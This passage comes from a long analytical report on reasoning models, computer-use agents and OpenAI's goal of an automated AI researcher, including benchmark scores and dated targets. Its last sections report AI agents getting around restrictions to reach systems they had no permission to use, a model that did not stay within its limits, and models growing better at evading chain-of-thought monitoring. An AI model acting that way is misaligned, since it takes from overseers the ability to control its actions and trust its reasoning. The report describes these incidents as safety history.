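The launch post also plotted o1's score in that contest in two graphs, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer. Both roughly followed the log-linear pattern that McGrew described for pre-training.

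OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had published the constants in their scaling law. Outsiders could see that more thinking helped but not how much compute it took. Still, the graph for thinking time showed a way to improve results without a larger pre-training run, at a time when OpenAI was struggling with Orion. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he considered this more important than anything o1 could yet do, and that he had wondered before the launch whether people would notice.

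The gains were uneven. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and found only modest scores. Brown explains such differences by saying that thinking helps most when a solution is easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, so it makes sense to keep trying possibilities, but thinking longer won't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. This can't be the whole explanation, because programmers can also check their code by running tests. Yet Lightman said that o1 was already better than he was at maths but not as good a software engineer.

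On launch day, Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds and that OpenAI was aiming for models that would think for "hours, days, even weeks" (quoted in *o1*, 2024). His 2026 slides list minutes for o3, the next model, and hours for the one that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They list days or weeks for current scaffolds, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its earlier results back to it. His forecast came true in under two years, but with help from scaffolds, which he hadn't counted on. As late as June 2025, he had advised developers not to spend six months building scaffolds, because better models would eventually replace them.

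A single test score is a poor measure of a model that can think for a second or a week. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute instead.

### DeepSeek-R1 as an outside test

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and published its method along with the model. R1 is the best outside check on what OpenAI's researchers had described. DeepSeek could not train on o1's full chain of thought because OpenAI kept it hidden, partly for competitive reasons.

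The most informative part of the project is R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to the V3 base model, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a required format. On AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

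R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose, as Brown's slides point out. DeepSeek did not reward length, so the model must have written more because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer. It also began stopping to re-examine its earlier steps, which supports Lightman and Brown's account that backtracking emerged from training without anyone designing it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then added more rounds. R1 scored 79.8% in the contest, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

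DeepSeek had also tried verifiers trained with process supervision, as well as tree search, in which the model explores many branches of a solution, but neither worked well enough to keep. Process supervision, the subject of OpenAI's main public paper on reasoning before o1, was therefore not necessary for a model about as good as o1, though OpenAI may have used it anyway.

R1 is strong evidence that the recipe works, but weaker evidence that a lab would have found it without o1. DeepSeek was already heading in this direction, having introduced its RL algorithm in a maths paper in February 2024, seven months before o1. But by the time it released R1, it also knew from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale RL on the chain of thought would work, which OpenAI's own researchers had been unsure of for years. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included answers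 written by OpenAI's models, and V3 may have learned some habits of reasoning from them.

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason by the same method. It used RL to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% in the contest. It then fine-tuned another copy on solutions that R1 had helped produce, a technique called distillation. That copy scored 72.6% without any RL of its own.

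The likely reason is that a small model seldom writes a long, correct solution by itself, so RL has little to reinforce, whereas distillation gives it hundreds of thousands of such solutions to copy. The same RL recipe had done far more for V3, which has 671 billion parameters, than for the Qwen model. Brown told Latent Space that he thinks reasoning models could have arrived somewhat earlier, but that the same approach on top of GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing. The Qwen result fits that view, though one comparison at one size can't show how strong a base model has to be.

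## Computer-use agents

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it had already been working on computer-use agents for at least seven months. Anthropic offered one to customers that October, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. Both companies returned to the idea behind Universe and World of Bits, in which an agent works from the screen, but they now used a language model to choose the actions.

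### How the loop works

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. A wrapper program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the request and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (the clinic's site is open, and "My bookings" is at the top right) and then outputs one action, such as a left click 1,140 pixels across and 62 down. The action can also be pressing a key, typing text, or scrolling. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The model checks whether the click worked and chooses the next action. This continues until the model reports that the task is finished, hands control to the user for a password or a payment, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

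Naming a position accurately is hard because the program often shrinks the screenshot first. If a screen 2,560 pixels wide is shrunk to 1,280, a 20-pixel checkbox becomes 10 pixels wide, and a click six pixels from its centre in the smaller picture misses. The model also receives only still pictures, so it can miss a message that appears and vanishes between two of them.

The loop gets expensive as well. If a screenshot takes up 1,000 tokens and the model rereads every earlier screenshot at each step, then over n steps it processes

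1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

which is 210,000 for a 20-step task and almost 1.3 million for a 50-step one. Developers reduce the cost by saving the results of earlier processing or by dropping old screenshots, though an agent that drops them may forget what it saw.

### Why long tasks came late

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

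| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that completes 95% of steps correctly looks competent in a short demonstration but is useless for an afternoon's office work. Small improvements in per-step accuracy make much longer tasks possible. Going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the errors, so the agent can complete tasks about five times as long at the same success rate.

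In *Computer Use*, yusu (2025), a researcher in Ohio State University's language-processing group, estimated that many uses of an unsupervised agent require it to complete at least 95% of its tasks. For 20-step tasks, that allows about one error that ruins the task in every 390 steps. An agent that completes half of such tasks makes one about every 29 steps. It would have to make these errors about 13 times less often to reach 95%, so its 50% success rate can make it look closer to being useful than it is.

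The formula ignores the fact that real agents can recover from some mistakes. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but notices and undoes four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to about 82%. The backtracking that the o1 team saw in mathematics is therefore very useful for computer-use agents, although it can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

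### From WebGPT to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI built its first language-model agent for the web before GPT-4 had finished training on images. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and copy passages, then write an answer with references. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate people who had done the task in the same browser. They then trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64. Raters preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' own 56% of the time. WebGPT could not fill in forms, so it could not do tasks such as booking a flight.

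In September 2022, Adept, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers, demonstrated ACT-1, a model that used a Chrome extension to click, type and scroll in ordinary web software. In one demonstration, a user described the house a family wanted and the agent searched a property site for it. In another, it entered records in the sales program Salesforce, a job that can take a person ten or more clicks. Adept chose these demonstrations, and ACT-1 never became a widely available product. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of his team.

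On 7 February 2024, The Information was the first to report that OpenAI was building such agents. Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024) relayed the report the next day and noted that it relied on one person with knowledge of the matter. McKay's *OpenAI Is Building Next-Generation AI Assistants That Can Use Your Device* describes two projects. One agent would take over the user's device to move data between documents or fill in expense reports, and might run partly on the device itself. The other would handle web tasks such as collecting information about companies or booking flights. *OpenAI's Next Act?* also describes two systems, the first for business software such as accounting programs, and notes that OpenAI had revealed no products or release dates.

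The leaked report was right that OpenAI was building these agents, but it only partly predicted the product. Operator, released eleven months later, was the web agent, and it ran in a browser on OpenAI's computers. The launch did not include the agent that takes over the user's own machine. The leak still shows that OpenAI was building computer-use agents by early 2024, when it had released image input but no reasoning model.

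Anthropic was the first to offer customers a computer-use agent, releasing a test version for developers on 22 October 2024 with its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company had trained the model on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised at how well it handled others. Anthropic also reported that Claude struggled with scrolling and dragging, and that in one demonstration it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

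OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025. According to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, it was a research preview for subscribers paying $200 a month, and OpenAI promised wider access and better handling of multi-step jobs such as scheduling meetings across calendars. In July 2025 the company combined Operator with Deep Research, its agent for writing reports from web sources, to make ChatGPT agent. The new agent could choose between a visual browser, a text browser and a command line. One typed command can replace a long series of clicks, so many tasks take fewer steps and, by the formula above, give the agent fewer chances to fail.

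ChatGPT agent had a cool reception. In yusu's view, it was slow, too expensive to make economic sense and, above all, unreliable. He still thought it contained solid technical improvements, and he blamed some of the disappointment on the hype beforehand.

### The H1 2025 strategy exhibit

OpenAI set out its expectations for agents in a strategy paper titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy" (H1 is the first half of the year), which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The exhibit list in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) dates the paper to 2 December 2024, 18 days before OpenAI announced o3 and seven weeks before it released Operator.

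Much of the published document is redacted, but BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* quotes the key passage at length. OpenAI planned to start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that could help with any task a smart, trustworthy person with a computer could do. It gave three reasons for the timing. Models like o2 and o3 were "finally smart enough to reliably perform agentic tasks". Tools like computer use could "boost ChatGPT's ability to take action". And multimodality, along with interfaces the model generates as needed, would let ChatGPT and its users express themselves in whatever way suited the task.

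The mention of o2 helps to confirm that the text is as old as its date, since OpenAI skipped that name and went from o1 to o3. The text also describes better reasoning as the change in the model, and computer use as a tool the improved model can start using. The word "finally" suggests that OpenAI had wanted such agents for some time and thought its earlier models too weak, which agrees with the leak from February. Oddly, the text mentions vision only as a means of communication, although an agent that works from screenshots needs it to find a button.

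Operator did not fit this reasoning. Its model used GPT-4o with further RL training, and OpenAI didn't move the product to o3 until May 2025. The first agent to use o3, in February of that year, was Deep Research, which reads web pages but doesn't operate software for the user.

| Plan in the exhibit | What happened |
|---|---|
| o2 and o3 perform agentic tasks | o3 in Deep Research, February 2025, and on general release in April; no o2 |
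| ChatGPT takes actions through computer use | Operator in January 2025, on a separate site; ChatGPT agent in July |
| An assistant that knows its user | ChatGPT could draw on all past conversations from April 2025 |
| Deep expertise, "starting with coding" | Codex, a coding agent, in May 2025 |
| A search index, so that ChatGPT can be the interface to the internet | Turley testified in April 2025 that a search tool of OpenAI's own was years away |

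Most of the parts arrived on time or nearly so, but journalists who read the same pages in 2025 disagreed about whether the parts added up to a super-assistant. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* described the plan as on track and cited Operator and the new memory. With the first half of the year almost over, BGR thought ChatGPT was not a super-assistant and could not tell whether OpenAI had made any progress towards one. The paper's wording allows both verdicts, because OpenAI had promised only to "start evolving" ChatGPT in the first half of the year, and almost any new feature would count as a start.

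OpenAI also wanted the assistant to create enough demand to support new ways of making money in the second half of the year, according to Laptop Mag's *An internal OpenAI doc reveals exactly how ChatGPT may become your "super-assistant" very soon* (2025). Redactions hide most of how it planned to do this, and guesses about the hidden text are unreliable. For example, a black bar covers the name of the rival OpenAI feared most. Laptop Mag concluded from the bar's length that it was Meta, while The Decoder, in *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, thought it was probably Elon Musk's xAI.

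Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the case on 22 April 2025, three months after Operator's launch. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025), he described the super-assistant as aspirational for now. Under cross-examination he also had to confirm that he had written, in a company document, that ChatGPT had "what we need to win", but he said he had meant the words to inspire his team. The Decoder quotes the same words from the strategy paper, so Turley evidently wrote at least part of it. His explanation covered only those words, but it is a reason to read the rest of the paper with some care, including the claim that the models could "reliably" perform agentic tasks. If the paper was written to motivate a product team, it is good evidence of what its managers wanted to build next but weaker evidence of how well the models worked.

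Turley's testimony needs the same caution, though he had the opposite incentive. He was supporting the government's proposal to make Google share its search data, so it suited him to present the assistant as something OpenAI could not yet build alone. *OpenAI would buy divested Chrome browser, executive says in US DOJ-Google trial* (Vasant, 2025) reports that he spoke of it as part of "an amazing future". His best-known estimate, five years, answered the judge's question about how long OpenAI would need, with Google's data, to release a tool that could compete with search, rather than a question about agents.

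According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, the judge still treated the super-assistant in that September's remedies opinion as something that might eventually come. ChatGPT agent had by then been on sale for more than six weeks. In June 2026, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was about to turn ChatGPT from a chatbot into a "superapp" built around agents that could book travel or manage calendars. The December 2024 paper had listed planning vacations and managing calendars among its everyday jobs. By this account, OpenAI was still preparing in June 2026 for the transformation it had planned to begin in early 2025.

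### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual test of computer use. It has 369 tasks in real programs, including a web browser, an email program, a spreadsheet and an image editor. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, for instance by opening the spreadsheet and reading the cells. Students who did not know the programs well completed 72.4% of the tasks.

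In July 2025 the benchmark's developers fixed several hundred faults in the tasks and checking scripts and called the corrected version OSWorld-Verified. Scores from before and after the fixes can be compared to see the trend, but not to the exact percentage point. The first row comes from the benchmark paper, and the companies reported the other figures themselves.

| Date | System | Test | Tasks completed |
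|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading a text list of what is on the screen | OSWorld | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps allowed |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's model for Operator | OSWorld | 38.1% |
| May 2025 | Operator with o3 | OSWorld | 42.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 61.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.7% |
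| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% |

Agents therefore rose from about a sixth of the student score to slightly above it in two years. In 2025 yusu wrote that agents scored 30–60% on the academic benchmarks and expected they might fall short of real autonomy "for years to come". The 30–60% range was out of date within months, but in March 2026 the best agent in the table still completed only three tasks in four, well below his 95% threshold.

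Scores on OSWorld 2.0 belong in a separate series from OSWorld scores because the tasks are different. Partial scores, which give credit for the part of a task that an agent completes, also need to be kept separate from full-completion scores. An agent that does 90% of every task and then fails would have a partial score of 90% and a full-completion score of zero. Partial scores are better for measuring progress on long tasks, where full completion stays near zero for a long time, but a customer who wants a flight booked will care about full completion.

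Outscoring the students also means less than it seems to. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark in 2025 and found that most of its tasks were simple and took only a few steps. If the average is ten steps, the formula implies that an agent that scores 75% on OSWorld would score 0.75⁵, or about 24%, on fifty-step tasks. Epoch AI also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with only a command line, and many more largely by writing scripts. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from better coding.

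### Vision, reasoning or practice

In early 2024 the main obstacle was vision, particularly finding the right place on the screen to click. GPT-4 did best in the original OSWorld tests when it read a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. Versions that had only the screenshot completed about 5% of the tasks. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) found something similar on live websites in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. The model described its next action in words, and when a person turned those words into the right click, it completed 51% of the tasks, so it could already plan about half of them. It did much worse when automatic methods were used to find the right element.

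Anthropic's launch supports this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, nearly doubled the best previous score for systems using only screenshots. Anthropic emphasised training it to count pixels accurately.

The next jump came with OpenAI's model for Operator, which scored 38.1%, while GPT-4o had scored about 5% from screenshots. The new model used GPT-4o's vision, so vision can't explain the jump. Part of the rise came from letting the agent take more steps. *Agent S2* (Agashe et al., 2025) compared agents under equal step limits, and OpenAI's model scored about 20% when limited to 15 steps. That is still four times GPT-4o's score, and the difference must come mostly from the training that OpenAI added. OpenAI described this training as RL for reasoning and for operating software, and has not published a test that separates the effects of the two.

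The closest thing to such a test came in May 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with o3, a much stronger reasoner, and the OSWorld score rose by less than five points. General reasoning ability, which the strategy paper had presented as what made agents possible, therefore seems to have added less on this benchmark than practice at using computers. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training at the same time, and because short tasks give an agent few chances to benefit from noticing its own mistakes. Reasoning probably matters more on long tasks.

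RL on computer tasks is therefore the most likely main cause of the gains after 2024, once models' vision was good enough for them to attempt such tasks. A language model supplies the prior knowledge that Universe's agents lacked, and yusu added that a long chain of thought lets the model explore several options and back out of bad ones. But he doubted that more RL in practice environments would be enough.

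His reason was that every website has its own rules. A task is an "issue" on GitHub, a "ticket" in Jira and a "card" in Trello. One shop asks for an address before payment, while another takes payment first and then asks the customer to open an account. Much of what an office worker knows also isn't written down, such as whose approval a purchase needs or which brand of coffee to reorder. An agent can't learn these things in a practice environment that doesn't contain them. OSWorld uses a fixed set of programs, so a high score there can't show how well an agent will do on an employer's own expenses system.

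## OpenAI's dated plan for an automated AI researcher

In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Bloomberg reported that the company had divided the route to AGI into five levels. Tom's Guide repeated the list in *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*. The list came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI had not confirmed it.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a natural conversation |
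| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level across a broad range of subjects |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions, independently or on instruction |
| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent things and add to human knowledge |
| 5 | Organizations | Do all the work of an organisation by itself |

OpenAI released reasoners and agents in the listed order, with o1 in September 2024 and Operator in January 2025. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because both projects were under way by February 2024 and whoever wrote the list could probably see which would be ready first. The definitions are also loose. If level 2 strictly requires human-level problem solving across a broad range of subjects, OpenAI was selling agents before its models had reached it. The levels leave out image input because they describe what an AI can accomplish, not what it takes in.

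Levels 4 and 5 were more of a forecast, since nothing OpenAI had released by 2024 came close to them. OpenAI gave no dates for these levels, but fifteen months later it published dates for a similar capability.

### The targets of October 2025

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI (2025) made two of its internal goals public. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said that by September 2026 the company planned to have AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of compute. By March 2028 it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher", his term for a system that could carry out larger research projects autonomously.

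These are the clearest long-range targets OpenAI has published. Its 2016 technical goals had no deadlines, and Altman's February 2025 roadmap mostly covered products that were nearly finished. Pachocki said OpenAI organised its work around the new dates, though he warned that they might be quite wrong. Altman added that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In the same hour, he described about $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centres and other infrastructure. A forecast of automated research helps to justify spending on that scale.

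Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do. He put this at about five hours, citing models that matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with five-hour sessions. He expected the figure to keep rising through better algorithms and more test-time compute, where he saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go". He argued that it would be reasonable to let a model use entire data centres to think about a problem that mattered as much as a scientific breakthrough.

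In an invented example, a model thinks for an hour on eight chips, using eight chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips would provide 72 million chip-hours in a month, nine million times as much, or nearly seven factors of ten. If each factor of ten brings the same improvement, as o1's launch graphs suggested, using the whole data centre for a month would bring about seven such improvements.

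The dates also imply a pace. Suppose the intern handles tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. Getting there from five hours takes

log₂(24 / 5) ≈ 2.3 doublings

in 11 months, or one doubling every five months or so. OpenAI has not defined a "larger research project", but if it means six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, the next stage takes

log₂(1,000 / 24) ≈ 5.4 doublings

in the 18 months from September 2026 to March 2028, which is one every 3.3 months. On these assumptions, progress would have to speed up after the intern arrived.

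The argument is weakest where it moves from contests to research. An olympiad problem comes with a complete statement and an automatic grader, but a research project may have neither. A week-long experiment also takes a week however fast the model is. Noam Brown had said that longer thinking helps most when a solution is easier to check than to find, but it can take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

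### How the wording changed

OpenAI described both goals several times over the following year, and not always in the same way.

| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers "meaningfully" | Carries out larger projects autonomously; "fully automated" |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous"; does tasks that take a person a few days | A system of many agents, due in 2028 |
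| June 2026 | Not mentioned | AI does "a significant fraction" of the research "in tandem" with people |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision |

The March wording comes from a summary of Heaven's (2026) article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. It shows that OpenAI had settled on tasks of "a few days" six months before the deadline and did not invent the criterion to suit the result. But the September definition no longer included the word "autonomous". An agent that needs correcting three times a day could meet that definition but would hardly meet the March one. In OpenAI's defence, interns normally work under supervision, and Altman had spoken in 2025 of an "intern-level AI research assistant".

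The larger change is that the intern no longer had to speed up research as a whole. In October 2025 it was supposed to make OpenAI's research meaningfully faster, but in September 2026 it only had to be able to do certain types of work.

Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave the June wording of the 2028 goal in *Built for broad benefit*, where they also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The wording did weaken, since "a significant fraction" has no lower limit. But Pachocki had said during the 2025 livestream that people would keep choosing which goals to pursue, so he may never have meant a lab that runs without them. OpenAI has kept the date but has not defined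 the goal strictly enough for outsiders to say in 2028 that it missed.

### Did the intern arrive on time?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. Many of those measurements concern how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That ratio counts an agent's hours whether or not it makes progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

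The success rates are more informative. OpenAI had another AI agent review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent being used had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4–8 hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

Those tasks are about one working day long. The definition of an intern mentions tasks of several days, but the announcement's text gives no success rate for them. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Such tasks are probably more common in open-ended work, so the published rates may be too high for research in general.

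OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gives newer figures that count only tasks agents completed without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that between March and October the completion rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If a three-day task consisted of three day-long tasks in a row, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent working alone would complete it about 4% of the time (0.35³ ≈ 0.04). The rate could be far higher if a person caught mistakes along the way. The September definition allows for this help, which the intern would need based on these figures.

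Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that some of the overall improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If people learn which jobs agents fail at and stop assigning them, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

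None of this shows whether the agents speed up research, which was the original test. OpenAI wrote in September that the overall pace of research would probably rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. For example, if agents do 60% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, a 100-day project takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, which is about twice as fast.

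The nearest thing to a measure of output is how fast the models improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an account of the November report on the Russian site iXBT, compares two estimates on a capability index that Epoch AI designed. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover different periods. Over roughly the last five months of that time, agent hours per researcher rose elevenfold. These figures do not yet show a large acceleration, though the index may lag behind the research and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer.

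Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, with models helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another that his own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas.

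The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The question closely follows the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if its effect, compared with 2024, is roughly that of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This level is close to what Pachocki had promised for the intern.

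EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) dates the model's launch to 17 November. It is the first model OpenAI has released at this level, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6 Astra, released three days before the intern announcement, therefore fell short of the High tier, although an unreleased model may have reached it. OpenAI's claim to have met its target is plausible under the September definition, but the case that it had met the October 2025 version by then is weaker.

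### Evidence from outside OpenAI's count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. By Anthropic's count, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks it gives to agents. A lab whose agents succeed at 80% of their tasks could still have automated very little if it gives them only a tenth of the work. Both companies used their own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and neither has published enough for outsiders to reproduce them.

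Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had people judge the results instead. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine answers their own question. Because the research was open-ended, the study tests the ability OpenAI promised for 2028 rather than the "well-defined" tasks of the intern. The findings are consistent with agents that have an intern's abilities but are some way from a researcher's.

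The writer Ramez Naam reached a less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's own data in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreting the company's results on real research tasks as flat. The success rates in the November report at least doubled between March and October, which is hard to reconcile with flat results unless the tasks differ or researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate. A fixed set of research tasks with outside judges would resolve much of this disagreement.

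### What leaders name as the next step

In March 2026 Pachocki described continual learning as "the thing that we're building" and "what we're working toward". Both quotations come from a summary of a podcast appearance, on the same web page as the transcript of OpenAI's 2025 livestream. In continual learning, a model keeps learning from its work after its main training ends. Today's models mostly keep the same parameters between releases. If an agent detects a corrupt data file on Monday, it can use that information on Tuesday only if the surrounding program puts a note about it into the context window.

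Notes may be enough for a three-day task, but over a six-month project they pile up, and they don't give the model the skill that a person gains by doing the same kind of work every day. Continual learning would therefore fill a gap between the intern and the researcher. It would also make safety testing harder, because a model that a lab tested in January would have changed somewhat by March. The quotations are too short to show whether Pachocki meant updating the parameters or something looser, such as a better memory, and they include no date.

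He also said that OpenAI was extending RL to longer tasks and to subjects where answers are hard to verify. That work addresses the main weakness of the argument from contests. Heaven's article quotes him describing the result as "a whole research lab in a data center".

Other leaders emphasised different things. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* quotes Greg Brockman calling GPT-5.5, the result of two years of research, "a beginning point". The Decoder guessed that it would be the foundation for better reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1 and o3. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more modest promise that Altman made in November, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. He said OpenAI would prioritise making its models "nice to work with" in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz found most feedback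 on the model negative. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, which is a serious fault in a research assistant.

### How safety decisions changed the schedule

OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026 after its agents got around restrictions and reached computer systems they had no permission to use. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with tighter controls. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

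On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and restricted the model to more secure systems. According to the September announcement, the number of GPUs assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the sample and that the total fell by only about 2%, so OpenAI shifted training to other models with little overall reduction.

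Axios reported that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. As with image input in 2023, OpenAI kept a finished ability largely inside the company, but this time because of the risk of misuse.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause on all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on any use of them with tools. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers missed one version and waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new one.

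So far, the decisions have moved releases and training runs but not the announced research dates. OpenAI claimed that it had achieved the intern goal on schedule and, in the same announcement, repeated the March 2028 target. It also wrote that it did not yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely, and that it would slow or stop if it could not keep a system under control. On the same day, Pachocki published an essay about the dangers of faster progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

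One of his reasons concerns the models' chain of thought, on which the plan depends. In October 2025 he had described it as a promising way to see what a model is really doing, provided that developers don't train the chain of thought to look good. Eleven months later, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he wrote that the reliability of this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

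## The order at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

OpenAI released image input, then a reasoning model, then a computer-use agent. Anthropic reversed the last two, offering computer use to developers four months before it had a reasoning model. In 2022, DeepMind tried to cover text, images and physical action with a single network. DeepSeek's main models handled only text until 2026.

### Anthropic's fundraising deck

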